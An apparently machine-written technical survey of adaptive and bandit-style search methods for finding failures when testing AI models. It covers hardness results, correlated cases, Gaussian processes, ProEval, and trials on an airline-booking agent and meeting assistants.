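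Feige and colleagues also showed that the greedy order takes almost four times as long as the best one on some problems, and that guaranteeing any factor below four is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee could therefore be used to solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently.

If the number of runs is fixed, the tester wants the highest chance of at least one failure. This version of the problem is called *maximum coverage*, and it has a different guarantee. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) notes that greedy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage, and that, again, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. In the example of ten faults, greedy has an 80% chance of finding a failure in two runs, while B and C together are certain to find one.

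The factor of four still holds when a bad case sometimes passes. The argument treats the result of every possible run as already decided by chance, so that each run, rather than each case, covers the possibilities in which it fails. The tester may repeat a case, and the greedy rule picks the run most likely to fail next. According to *A Local Search Algorithm for the Min-Sum Submodular Cover Problem* (2022), Streeter and Golovin first proved the same factor for a wider class of problems, in which a step adds less the more the searcher has already done. The argument does not hold if harmless cases can also fail, because a failure then no longer ends the search.

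### Why counting failures is harder

No comparable guarantee exists when the tester wants to find as many bad cases as possible. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the pool can always find at least a fixed fraction of what the best policy finds, however small that fraction is.

Jiang gives the full proof in *Efficient Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*. It uses a pool containing a hidden group of bad cases, the "treasure", whose location is encoded in a small "secret set" of other cases. In one example, the pool has 2³² cases (about 4.3 billion) and the budget is 256 runs. The pool includes 65,536 groups of 256 cases, and exactly one group consists entirely of bad cases. Nearly all the other cases are isolated, and each is bad with probability 29%. But 128 of them, which look just like the rest, encode the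 number of the bad group.

That number has 16 binary digits, each determined by eight secret cases. The eight cases form four pairs, and the digit is 1 if an odd number of pairs contain a bad case. Each pair has a 50% chance of containing a bad case, so if the tester knows about only three of the pairs, the digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model's probabilities for the groups don't change until the tester has results from all four pairs.

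With unlimited computing, the tester can find the secret set before making a single run. They query the model for how the probability of some group would change if four particular isolated cases were bad, and repeat the query for every possible set of four. Any change reveals the secret cases. The tester then runs those 128 cases, works out the number and spends the other 128 runs on the bad group, finding about 165 bad cases in all. A policy that makes far fewer than 10²⁰ such queries has almost no chance of finding the secret set, so it can do little better than run isolated cases, which yields about 75 bad cases.

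In this construction, the best policy's advantage grows without limit as the pool grows, but only in proportion to the square root of log n. The advantage is a factor of 2.2 with 4.3 billion cases, and a factor of ten would require a pool size almost 400 digits long. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence that practical policies do badly on pools of realistic size.

The construction also shows why finding a single failure is easier than finding many. The isolated cases fail 29% of the time, so any tester finds a failure after three or four runs on average. Knowing the secret helps only a tester who wants to find many failures.

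### Needing a certain number of failures

A developer may want several examples of a failure before trying to repair it. *Cost effective active search* (Jiang, Moseley and Garnett, 2019) studies how to find a required number of targets with as few queries as possible.

The best first move can change when the tester needs to find two failures instead of one. In the earlier example, with an unlimited supply of isolated cases, finding one failure takes an average of 2.5 runs for a greedy tester, who tries isolated cases, and 2.75 for one who tries the group first. Finding two takes an average of 5 runs with isolated cases alone but 4.8 if the tester tries the group first, because if the first case from the group fails, the next one is certain to fail too.

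As with the count, the exact solution takes far too much computing, so Jiang and colleagues use an approximation. To estimate how many more runs it will take to find r bad cases, the tester lists the current probabilities from highest to lowest and adds them up until the total reaches r. The score of a case is then

1 + p(x) × (runs needed for r − 1 more, if x is bad) + (1 − p(x)) × (runs needed for r more, if x is not bad),

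and the tester runs the case with the lowest score. The estimate is usually too high, since it ignores how much later discoveries will raise the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues got better results by planning for only the next 20 targets or so, even when they needed more.

On nine pools of drug compounds, this policy found 50 targets in 56 queries on average, while greedy search took 216. For 200 targets, the averages were 255 and 587. Greedy search would use up the targets around one discovery and then need many queries to find another cluster. On the alloys, where targets are more common, the nonmyopic policy saved only about 8%. These searches also started from a known target.

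The theoretical barrier is higher here than for the count. Jiang and colleagues proved that any efficient policy can need more queries than the best one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^0.16, where n is the number of cases in the pool. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 4 for 10,000 cases and 9 for a million. The difficult pools in their proof require about n^0.32 targets, or 19 out of 10,000 and 83 out of a million, so the result doesn't conflict with the factor of four for a single failure.

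A tester who must fix the entire order in advance can get a guarantee for any required number of failures. Bansal, Batra and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Improved Approximations for Min Sum Vertex Cover*. It is called generalized min-sum set cover, and an element counts as covered only after a set number of hits. *A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover* (2026) has since brought the guarantee close to the limit of four. However, the guarantee compares the algorithm only with the best fixed order. The main reason to use active search when one failure is not enough is that it can respond to the first failure by trying similar cases, which a fixed order can't do.

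### Running cases in batches

Testers often run cases in batches, which saves time but means choosing each batch before seeing its results. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2018 that, compared with running one case at a time, using batches of b cases with a total budget of T can reduce the number of bad cases found by a factor proportional to b/log T. They constructed pools in which the tester learns from each result whether to turn left or right in a branching tree, and the correct path leads to a large group of bad cases. A tester who runs one case at a time can follow this path, but one who runs batches has to guess the turns in advance and wastes most of the runs on wrong branches.

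Results were much better on real pools. In ten drug searches with 500 queries each, the nonmyopic policy found 295 targets when it chose queries one at a time, and greedy search found 270. With batches of 50, a version of the nonmyopic policy designed for batches found 281 and greedy search found 240. With batches of 100, they found 264 and 208.

A tester can build a batch by picking cases one at a time, assuming a result for each earlier pick before it has been run. Jiang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the assumed results, and treating every earlier pick as harmless nearly always worked best. This lowers the estimated probability that similar cases will fail, which spreads the batch across the pool.

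For a tester who needs only one failure, that assumption doesn't change the order of testing, because the greedy order is already chosen as if every earlier case had passed. Running the cases in batches of b adds at most b − 1 runs, all in the last batch after the first failure. In the earlier example with 20 bad scenarios among 10,000, finding one takes about 476 runs if each run gives a definite answer. At 94 minutes per run, that is 31 days of testing one scenario at a time, or about 16 hours in batches of 50. At $48 per run, the extra runs in the last batch would cost at most about $2,350.

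### Finding different kinds of failure

A policy that counts bad cases may find the same fault over and over again. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, sort the targets into classes and make each further discovery in a class worth less than the last. Their main choice of score is the sum over classes of

ln(1 + number found in that class).

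Suppose a tester finds ten bad cases. If all ten involve refunds, the score is ln 11, or 2.4. If five involve refunds and five involve leaked passenger details, the score is 3.6. If all ten are different kinds of failure, it is 6.9. The choice of the next case therefore depends on how likely it is to be bad and how many failures of that kind the tester already has.

Their policy looks ahead much as efficient nonmyopic search does. But the value of a set of cases is no longer the sum of their probabilities, so the policy builds the imagined final batch one case at a time, each time adding the case that raises the expected score most. In their experiments, including drug searches, it found a better balance of classes than the policies it was compared with. The tester has to define the classes in advance and supply a model that predicts each case's class, so the method can't reward a kind of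 failure that nobody has thought of.

Nguyen and Garnett proved that there is still no constant-factor guarantee for a wide range of scores with diminishing returns, including the logarithm. Their proof requires the score to grow without limit as discoveries accumulate, so it doesn't cover a tester who counts only the first failure of each kind.

### Adding a cheap, less reliable test

A tester may also have a quicker way to check a case, such as running a smaller model or asking a language model to predict the outcome. Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett consider a slow, exact oracle and a fast, noisy one that run in parallel in *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021). Only targets that the exact oracle confirms count towards the total.

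In their policy, a cheap test is valuable if its result could change which cases get an expensive run. Suppose the weakest case on the tester's current list for expensive runs has a 10% chance of being bad, and a case not on the list has a 5% chance. The cheap test flags 80% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones. If it flags the second case, that case's probability rises to 30% and it replaces the weakest one. This happens 13.5% of the time and adds about 0.2 to the expected number of bad cases found, so the cheap test is worth about 0.027 of a bad case. If the second case had only a 1% chance of being bad, a flag would raise its probability to 7%, which is too low to replace the weakest case, so the test would be worth nothing.

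Nguyen and colleagues report that their policy did much better than competing policies on scientific data. The hardness theorem also applies here, even if the faster oracle is always right, because making a few times as many queries does not help find the secret set.

For a single failure, there is again a simple rule. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a search in which a language model writes candidate answers, a cheap program scores them, and an expensive verifier checks some of them until one is correct. A tester who generates scenarios and looks for a failure has the same problem, with a failure in place of a correct answer. If the tester knows how likely each score is and what it implies about a candidate, the best policy is to verify a candidate only if its chance of success is above a threshold τ, which solves

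(cost of verifying) × (average of max(chance − τ, 0) over all candidates) = τ × (cost of generating and scoring).

The expected total cost is then the cost of one verification divided by τ.

Suppose generating and scoring a scenario costs $1 and a full run costs $48. The score flags 2% of scenarios, and 5% of the flagged ones are bad. Bad scenarios make up 0.2% of the total, so the score misses half of them. The threshold is 2.4%, so the tester should run every flagged scenario and skip the rest. Finding a failure then costs about $1,960 on average, over 90% less than the $24,000 it would cost with full runs on every scenario.

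A tester usually doesn't know beforehand what the scores imply. Dughmi and colleagues designed a policy that uses the scores only to rank candidates. It works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates new candidates, ranks all the unverified ones and verifies those at the top. They proved that, in expectation, it uses at most 154 times the resources of a policy with full knowledge. That factor is too large to be useful for planning, but it holds for both easy and hard problems.

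In practice, the policy did much better than the worst case. It always found a correct answer on competition problems for which the language model had produced at least one. The most efficient fixed plan that also always succeeded used 2.9 times as many resources in mathematics and 5.5 times as many in programming.

The guarantee requires that a higher score never mean a lower chance of success. If bad scenarios could have any score, the tester would have to do full runs across the whole range to find out which scores matter. Dughmi and colleagues proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Without one, the search can cost more than it would with full knowledge, by a factor of up to roughly the ratio of the two prices, which is 48 in the example. A smaller model is therefore a useful guide only if the model under test is also more likely to do badly in the scenarios where the smaller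 one does.

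## When cases are not independent

The theorems on best-arm identification assume independent cases, which covers two assumptions, one about the noise in the results and one about the failure rates. People often confuse the two, but they have very different effects on how many evaluations a search needs.

### Noise and failure rates

Independent noise means that, given the failure rates, a failure in one run doesn't change the probability of a failure in another. Unrelated failure rates mean that the tester learns nothing about one scenario from the failure rate of another.

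Either assumption can hold without the other. Two refund scenarios may have almost the same failure rate even though the model generates its responses independently in each run. Unrelated scenarios may also fail together because the simulated booking system broke down during both runs.

The number of runs needed grows with the number of cases because the theorems treat the failure rates as unrelated. In an earlier example, 100 cases each fail in 1% of runs, and showing that none fails in more than 5% takes at least 10,700 runs, or 107 per case. Suppose the tester knows that all 100 cases have the same failure rate, but not what it is. The minimum then falls to 107 runs in total, on any of the cases, even though the noise is still as independent as before. If the cases form ten groups with a common rate in each, the minimum is about 1,070.

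The higher limit comes from having to rule out 100 alternatives, each with a different bad case. A tester who knows that the cases are alike can rule out all 100 alternatives before the first run.

Dependent noise causes a different problem by making repeated runs less informative. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 runs give about the same precision as 8.5 independent runs. The tester can reduce the correlation by spreading the runs over different days, servers and simulated customers.

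### What a pass tells the tester

Suppose 10,000 scenarios fall into 100 families of 100, all the bad scenarios are in one family, and one run shows for certain whether a scenario is bad. One tester runs the scenarios in random order. Another runs one scenario from each family, then a second from each, and so on. The table gives the average number of runs.

| Bad scenarios in the family | First failure, random order | First failure, one per family in turn | Next failure, staying in that family |
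|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 | 196 | 149 | 2 |
| 20 | 476 | 431 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,667 | 1,634 | 20 |

Going through the families in turn saves at most 50 tries. That halves the search when every scenario in the family is bad, but makes little difference when only 20 are.

The reason is that the tester learns more from a pass when families are either all bad or all harmless, since one pass then rules out the other 99 scenarios in that family. If the bad family contains only 20 bad scenarios, a pass lowers the chance that the tested family is the bad one from 1% to 0.8%, so the tester still has to come back to it later.

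A failure is far more informative than a pass. Once the tester has found one of the 20 bad scenarios, 19 of the other 99 in its family are also bad, so finding the next failure takes about five more tries when searching that family, compared with 476 in random order. Knowing how cases are related therefore helps before the first failure only if passes are informative, but it can help a great deal afterwards.

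Noise makes passes less informative too. If all 100 scenarios in one family are bad but each fails in only 30% of runs, finding a failure takes about 284 runs when going through the families in turn, compared with 330 in random order. This saves nearly as many runs as before, but they now make up only a seventh of the search instead of half.

### Linking results from the same round

Gupta, Joshi and Yağan (2021), in *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider arms whose results would be correlated if someone tried them at the same time. Their main example is advertising, where a person who likes one tennis advertisement will probably like another. The searcher shows each person only one advertisement, but knows upper bounds, called pseudo-rewards, on the average result of one arm given a particular result from another.

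In testing, a round could be one simulated customer, drawn at random, who might try any of the scenarios. Suppose the tester knows that scenario B fails for at most 50% of the customers for whom A fails, and for at most 10% of the others. If A turns out to fail for 30% of customers, B can fail for at most 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%, so the tester can rule out B as the worst scenario without running it.

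Gupta and colleagues use such bounds in an algorithm based on LUCB. In their upper limit on the number of samples it needs, the term that grows with log(1/δ) includes only the "competitive" arms, those the bounds can't rule out, and there may be as few as two of them. When they searched for the best-rated of 18 film genres, their algorithm needed fewer samples than methods that ignore correlation.

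The tester has to know the bounds beforehand, from expert knowledge or from a pilot study in which each person tries every arm. Where a bound is unknown, the tester can use the highest possible result instead. If no bounds are known, the problem becomes ordinary best-arm identification. A bound that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can eliminate the worst case before the tester has run it.

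Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, require no such knowledge, but the searcher must be able to try several arms in the same round. The method compares arms by the differences between their results. For results between 0 and 1, the cost of eliminating an arm is proportional to

(variance of the difference)/gap² + 1/gap,

apart from a logarithm, where the gap is the distance to some better arm. The searcher gets the benefit of whichever better arm makes this smallest.

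Suppose A fails for 20% of simulated customers and B for 15%. If the two fail independently, the variance of the difference is 0.2875 and the formula gives 135. If every customer who makes B fail also makes A fail, the results differ for only 5% of customers. The variance is then 0.0475 and the formula gives 39.

Comparing an arm with a closely correlated one can take few samples, so even an eliminated arm may be useful for comparison. The algorithm of Saad and colleagues therefore keeps sampling an arm for a while after eliminating it. An arm eliminated in round 10 stays in use until round 820, or until the search ends if that comes first.

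Both methods depend on runs that share something random, such as the customer. If two refund scenarios are run separately, with different customers and different random word choices, their noise is uncorrelated, however similar their failure rates are. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish correlated results from related averages. The covariance method has to run every case at least twice, so a very long list is still a problem. It suits comparing a few models on the same questions, because a hard question tends to make several of them fail at once.

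### Filling in a table of scores

Another group of methods uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) look for the best model or prompt without filling in every cell. Here the rows are the arms, and the questions are the samples.

They assume that the table has low rank, which means that a few numbers for each row and each column are enough to reproduce it approximately. With rank one, each score is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. One of their tables had 205 prompts and 784 questions, or 160,720 cells. If its rank were exactly one, 988 suitably placed scores would determine all the others.

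The algorithm predicts the missing scores 64 times, leaving out different results each time, and treats disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty. It picks the row with the highest plausible average, then the question in that row whose score is most uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that uses confidence bounds and no predictions. Using predictions reduced the evaluations needed by about 10% of the table on the hardest comparisons, which were between similar prompts, but the simpler version did slightly better on easy ones.

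Predicted scores can also be consistently too high or too low. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects for this by checking predictions on randomly chosen questions. Suppose a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions and got 150 right, and the table predicts 640 correct answers among the other 800. Without correction, the estimated score is 79%. If the model does 10 percentage points worse than predicted on a random sample of the 800, the correction subtracts 80 correct answers and the estimate falls to 71%.

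The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. With the best weighting, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and real scores roughly halves the variance. In trials with results from thousands of models, to identify the best model 95% of the time, the method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the version without predictions. A third version, which treated predicted scores as real ones, did worst throughout.

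A tester who looks for bad cases has a different problem, because the arms are the columns and there may be only one new row. The results are still a useful warning against counting a predicted pass as an actual one, although predictions can help decide which case to run next. The correction also relies on choosing the questions at random, so the checks need different weights if the tester picks the questions most likely to fail.

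### Gaussian processes

To use a Gaussian process, as Ha did for subgroups, the tester supplies an expected failure rate for every case and a covariance for every pair. If two cases start with the same expected rate and the same variance, and there is no noise, the update after a run on one of them is

new prediction for the other = old prediction + correlation × (result − old prediction),

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0.

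In the example with 20 bad scenarios in one family, every scenario starts with a 0.2% predicted chance of failure, and two scenarios in the same family have a correlation of 0.19. A failure raises the prediction for the rest of its family to 19%, while a pass lowers it to 0.16%. The formula reproduces the example's result that a failure changes the predictions much more than a pass does.

Testers rarely know the families, so they usually base the covariance on distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The closer the embeddings of two cases are, the higher the correlation testers assume between them.

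*AutoODD* (2025) describes a search of this kind, tested on a classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers created failures by leaving certain inputs out of the training data. A language model proposed what to try next, and the Gaussian process overrode it in a set share of the steps. The search's advantage over random choice grew with the number of possible inputs. When there were few, it did about as well as random choice because the Gaussian process had too few points to learn from. The results also depended on the embeddings, which placed digits closer together than colours.

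The methods use different links, and only some of the experiments treated test cases as arms:

| Method | What is linked | How the searcher knows | Arms in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-rewards | Results in the same round | Bounds known beforehand | Recommendations, such as film genres |
| Covariance-adaptive search | Results in the same round | Estimated during the search | Simulated arms |
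| Low-rank tables | Scores of similar models on similar questions | Estimated from the table | Models and prompts |
| Gaussian processes | Failure rates of similar cases | Embeddings or earlier results | Test inputs |

### ProEval: learning from earlier models

A tester often has results from earlier models on the same questions. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these to set up the Gaussian process before running the new model. Each score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A question's expected score is the share of earlier models that failed it, and the covariance of two questions' scores depends on how often the same models failed both.

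For questions without a history, Huang and colleagues use embeddings instead, so the process can make predictions about newly written questions. In one version, a small neural network adjusts the embeddings so that the distances fit the earlier results better. They used the embedding versions in their searches for failures.

The rule for seeking failures has two steps:

1. Keep only the questions for which (predicted score + β × standard deviation) is at least a threshold λ.
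2. Among these, run the question whose score is most uncertain.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0, and three questions have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.3. The rule excludes the question with a score of 0.3. If the prediction of 0.55 is less certain than the prediction of 0.9, the rule chooses the 0.55 question, although it is less likely to produce a failure. This spreads the search over different kinds of failure. A tester who needs only one failure would do better with the greedy choice, which is the 0.9 question.

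The rule gives little guidance when failures are very rare. If every question has a 0.2% chance of failing, the standard deviation is about 0.045, so all the questions pass the first step if β is above about 11, and none do otherwise.

The method can also generate new questions. It gives a language model existing questions that the process predicts will cause failures, and prompts the model for harder ones with the same pattern of reasoning. In another version, a bandit algorithm also chooses a topic for each new question, so that the search doesn't keep producing variations on one theme.

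Huang and colleagues searched for failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0, with 100 questions per search. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The ranges cover different versions of the method.

| Search | StrategyQA: failures | Runs to first failure | GSM8K: failures | Runs to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
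| Existing questions, random | 17% | 9.3 | 7% | 11.7 |
| Existing questions, guided | 46–48% | 3–4 | 28–30% | 4 |
| New questions, unguided | 30% | 3.7 | 7% | 27 |
| New questions, guided | 26–40% | 2–4.7 | 21–31% | 3.3–7.7 |

With existing questions, testing with guidance found three to four times as many failures as testing without it. The gain was similar for new mathematics problems, but on StrategyQA the unguided generator did about as well as the guided ones. On StrategyQA, guidance helped more with GPT-5, which failed 15% to 19% of the guided questions and 5% of the unguided ones.

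One comparison was meant to show that the choice of example questions matters. When the examples were chosen at random, 6% of the new mathematics problems caused failures, compared with 28% when the process chose the examples. But only the prompt for the process-chosen examples included an instruction to mimic their reasoning, so that instruction may explain part of the gain.

Some of the failures may come from faulty questions. One published example asks how many jelly beans go into each of two bowls when someone divides 85 equally, which has no whole-number answer. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the generator's answer was wrong for eight. The tested model was also wrong on seven of those, and on five it gave the same wrong answer as the generator, so it would have been marked correct. They conclude that the reported failure rates are, if anything,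 too low. That is plausible for these 80 questions, but the check is small.

ProEval also estimates a model's average failure rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it estimated the rate to within one percentage point using 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. With earlier models' scores as the prior, one or two runs were often enough. That few runs provide very little information about the new model, so the estimate is accurate only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

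To guard against a poor match, Huang and colleagues group models that make similar mistakes on other benchmarks. They use only the models in the new model's group, and the method abstains if there are fewer than three. It abstained in 17 of 78 trials. The average error was 2.7 percentage points in the other 61, compared with 3.9 across all 78 when it never abstained.

Using all the earlier models, with no grouping and no abstentions, was simpler and did about as well. The average error over all 78 trials was 2.8 points, and the median error was 1.3 points instead of 1.1. Huang and colleagues tested the abstention rule only on estimates of the average, so it is unclear whether it would help a search for failures. The rule also needs the new model's results on other benchmarks, which a tester may not have.

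### The evidence that failures are correlated

ProEval assumes that failures on different questions are correlated. As evidence, Huang and colleagues plot the covariances between questions, computed from five models' results. The plots show large blocks of questions that the same models tend to fail, and other blocks with the opposite pattern.

These blocks are weak evidence because the selection of questions would create them anyway. Huang and colleagues removed the questions on which all five models had the same result, sorted the rest by average covariance, and showed the 25 highest and 25 lowest.

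Suppose coin tosses had decided every result. Five models can produce 30 patterns with at least one pass and one failure. If 600 questions remain after the filtering, about 20 would share each pattern. Sorting by average covariance would put one pattern at the top and its exact opposite at the bottom. The picture would then show two blocks of perfectly matched questions, although the questions were unrelated.

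Comparisons between models are better evidence. On StrategyQA and on another set of mathematics problems, every pair of models had positively correlated results, so questions that were hard for one tended to be hard for others. This supports starting with questions that earlier models failed, but it doesn't show that a new model's failure on one question helps predict its failure on another. The search depends on such predictions to choose later questions based on earlier results.

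The search results don't settle this either. Guided search clearly beat random choice, but Huang and colleagues did not compare it with trying the questions in order of how many earlier models had failed them, so much of the gain could come from knowing which questions are hard. The failures were also common, at 7% to 17% of existing questions, so the trials are weak evidence about searching for a failure that affects one case in 500.

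### When similarity misleads

A correct probability model doesn't guarantee that the tester can compute the best search, as the pool with a secret set showed. A wrong model can also lead the tester away from the failures.

Some scenarios fail even though similar ones pass. An airline agent might fail only when a booking reference contains a certain string of characters, whatever the customer wants. Suppose 20 such scenarios lie in 20 different families. A tester who believes that each family is either all bad or all harmless runs one scenario from each family and stops if none fails. The chance of missing all 20 is 82%, compared with 80% if they were all in one family. This search is no worse than running 100 scenarios picked at random, but a tester who sees no failures will be much more confident in the result.

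The opposite mistake is to keep testing similar cases after an isolated failure. A tester can waste fewer tests by allowing for both an isolated failure and a cluster. Suppose the two are equally likely, and a cluster would mean that 20 of the 100 scenarios in the failure's family are bad. After ten other scenarios in the family pass, the probability of a cluster has fallen to about 10%, and the tester should look elsewhere.

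Small changes in wording can also reverse the outcome. "Cancel my flight only if I get a full refund" and "Cancel my flight even if I don't get a full refund" share most of their words, but the agent should act differently. If an embedding puts the two requests at almost the same point, the Gaussian process will predict almost the same result for both. Distance measures similarity of subject or wording, but something else may cause the failure, such as a negation or the order of two instructions.

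A better embedding can help. When Huang and colleagues estimated Gemini's average on StrategyQA with four embedding models, the error ranged from 4 to 9 percentage points. But the trial was small, and an accurate estimate of the average doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for individual cases.

The model under test may also be unlike earlier models. Huang and colleagues estimated the failure rate of Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K using about 13 questions. Their estimate was off by 30 percentage points when they used earlier models' scores as the prior, and by 6 when they sampled questions at random. A new model can differ from old ones because it is weaker, as Gemma was, or because its developer trained it in a new way.

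The version of ProEval that uses earlier scores directly misses failures that appear for the first time in a new model. If every earlier model passed a question, the question's expected score and variance are both 0. No result on any other question can change that prediction, so the search will never choose the question. Yet 15 passes from 15 models are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% among similar models, at 95% confidence.

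A simple safeguard is to choose some cases at random. If every fourth run is random, finding the first failure takes, on average, at most about four times as many runs as a fully random search, however bad the predictions are. If 20 of 10,000 scenarios fail, that limit is about 1,900 runs. Making half the runs random lowers it to about 950 but leaves fewer runs for following up good predictions.

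### Lists that grow and models that change

Most of the theory also assumes a fixed list of cases. Zhou and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which needs a table of fixed size. Testers add cases when a product gains a feature, when users report a problem, or when an earlier failure suggests a new one to try. A new case has an empty column in the table, so nothing links it to the others until some model has answered it.

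Embeddings solve part of the problem, since they let a Gaussian process predict a failure rate for any new text. But if the airline agent starts to book hotels, the first hotel scenarios may lie far from everything the tester has run. The process then falls back on its starting assumption and predicts about the same failure rate for all of them.

On an open-ended list, the share of bad cases is fixed only if the source of new cases stays the same. A generator that learns from earlier failures will write a larger share of bad cases as the search goes on. In ProEval, the share of generated questions that the tested model fails therefore depends on the generator as well as the model.

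The other assumption is that the model stays the same throughout the test. Saad and colleagues explicitly assume that every round is an independent draw from the same distribution. This is hard to guarantee in a long test. At 94 minutes per run, 10,000 runs take about 650 days one at a time, or 13 days with 50 running at once. Meanwhile, a supplier may update the model, or a developer may fix the first failures before the search ends. A change of grader can also break this assumption. A supplier's upgrade to the grader made MagicSchool's pass rate collapse in a day.

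Combining results from before and after a change can give false reassurance. In the earlier plan, 59 clean runs were enough to clear a case at a threshold of 5%. If 30 of those runs came from an older version, only 29 are direct evidence about the current one, and a case with a 5% failure rate passes all 29 runs 23% of the time.

The tester can record the version with every result and rerun a few known cases at intervals. Suppose ten known bad cases each fail half the time, and the tester runs each ten times. About 50 of the 100 runs should fail, with a standard deviation of 5. If only 30 fail, something has almost certainly changed. This check won't detect a change that affects only other cases.

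Results from the old version are still useful after a change. The tester can treat that version like any other earlier model, using its failures to decide where to look first and counting only new runs as evidence about the current version.

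## What adaptive search has found in tests of AI models

Researchers have tried adaptive search on booking agents, meeting assistants, chatbots and robots, and it usually finds more failures than random testing. Most of these trials measured the total number of failures found in systems that failed often, so they are weaker evidence for a tester who needs to find one rare failure.

### Replaying an airline agent's recorded runs

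Maji and Chowdhury's test of an airline-booking agent is the trial closest to the bandit model, with each scenario as an arm. They took 50 scenarios from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, and added 20 of their own. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. A program checked each run for failure by comparing the agent's actions and the final bookings with a reference solution.

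This produced 824 recorded runs. Maji and Chowdhury then compared six policies by replaying these runs, without running the agent again. Each time a policy picked a scenario, it received the next unused result for that scenario. They repeated the replay 30 times, shuffling the results each time but giving every policy the same order.

A failure earned 5 points if the scenario called for an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it called for some other change to a booking, and 1 if the customer only wanted information. The policies were:

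- **Uniform:** go through all the scenarios in a shuffled order, then start again.
- **Random:** pick any scenario that still has unused results.
- **Failure rate:** run the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, counting untried ones as 100%, but pick at random one time in ten.
- **Risk-aware:** do the same, but multiply each failure rate by the scenario's points.
- **Thompson sampling:** use the rule described earlier, but multiply each failure rate drawn from the posterior by the scenario's points.
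- **Contextual Thompson sampling:** do the same, but also predict each failure rate from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. The prediction carries as much weight as two runs.

The table compares their scores with those of an oracle with advance access to every recorded result. With 50 runs, the oracle finds 50 failures worth 5 points each, or 250 points. The number of failures is the study's figure for dollars spent multiplied by its figure for failures per dollar.

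| Policy | Points in 50 runs | Share of oracle's score | Failures in 50 runs | Share of oracle's score in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2 | 25% | 22 | 37% |
| Random | 59.9 | 24% | 21 | 37% |
| Failure rate | 166.2 | 66% | 42 | 70% |
| Risk-aware | 205.3 | 82% | 42 | 83% |
| Thompson sampling | 204.5 | 82% | 41 | 90% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 215.4 | 86% | 44 | 90% |

The scenario features added 10.9 points at 50 runs, worth about two serious failures, and 9.7 points at 100 runs. From 150 runs on, they made no detectable difference, because by then the policy had enough results from the scenarios themselves. At 100 runs, the simple risk-aware rule had the highest score, though its lead could be due to chance. It fell well behind Thompson sampling at 300 and 500 runs, when it was still picking one scenario in ten at random.

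### Where the extra points came from

In 50 runs, contextual Thompson sampling scored 3.5 times as many points as uniform testing. It found twice as many failures, and each was worth 1.7 times as many points on average. The points depend only on the scenario's description, so a tester could get much of the increase in points per failure without adaptive search, by starting with the scenarios worth 5 points. None of the six policies used that approach alone.

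The score also counts repeated failures of the same scenario. Uniform testing ran 50 different scenarios, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. Contextual Thompson sampling had only about six passes in 50 runs, which suggests that it found a few scenarios that nearly always fail and kept running them. Its 44 failures came from at least three scenarios, because no scenario had more than 17 recorded runs, but Maji and Chowdhury did not measure the exact number. They warn that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. A developer who wanted to find many different scenarios to repair might have done better with uniform testing.

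Failures were also common, at about 350 of the 824 recorded runs (43%). A tester who picks runs at random would see the first failure after 2.3 runs on average, so a cleverer search could save almost no runs in finding it.

Maji and Chowdhury conclude that adaptive search helps most when the budget is small. By 700 runs, all four adaptive policies had almost the same score as the oracle, and uniform testing had reached 81%. This is partly because each recorded failure counts only once in the replay, so the supply eventually runs out. In a live test with the same scoring, a tester could keep collecting points from the worst scenario indefinitely.

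They also name the assumption that the arms are independent as a limitation. Plain Thompson sampling ignores any links between scenarios, and the contextual version captures them only roughly, through the scenarios' features.

### Questions about meetings

Failures were much less common in a trial at Microsoft. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for mistakes by AI assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Their method writes new questions as it goes, so the arms are types of reasoning, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order. Each round has four steps:

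1. A planning model looks at the earlier results and chooses which types of reasoning to test. It doesn't see the transcript.
2. A second model writes ten natural questions of those types, and the system discards any that are too similar to earlier ones.
3. The assistant answers them.
4. A grading model, which sees only the transcript, question and answer, scores faithfulness and completeness from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

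A search lasts 20 rounds, or up to 200 questions. The researchers ran several versions three times on each of five transcripts:

| Version | Questions that caused a failure | Minutes per search |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.1% | 35 |
| One question at a time | 6.5% | 153 |
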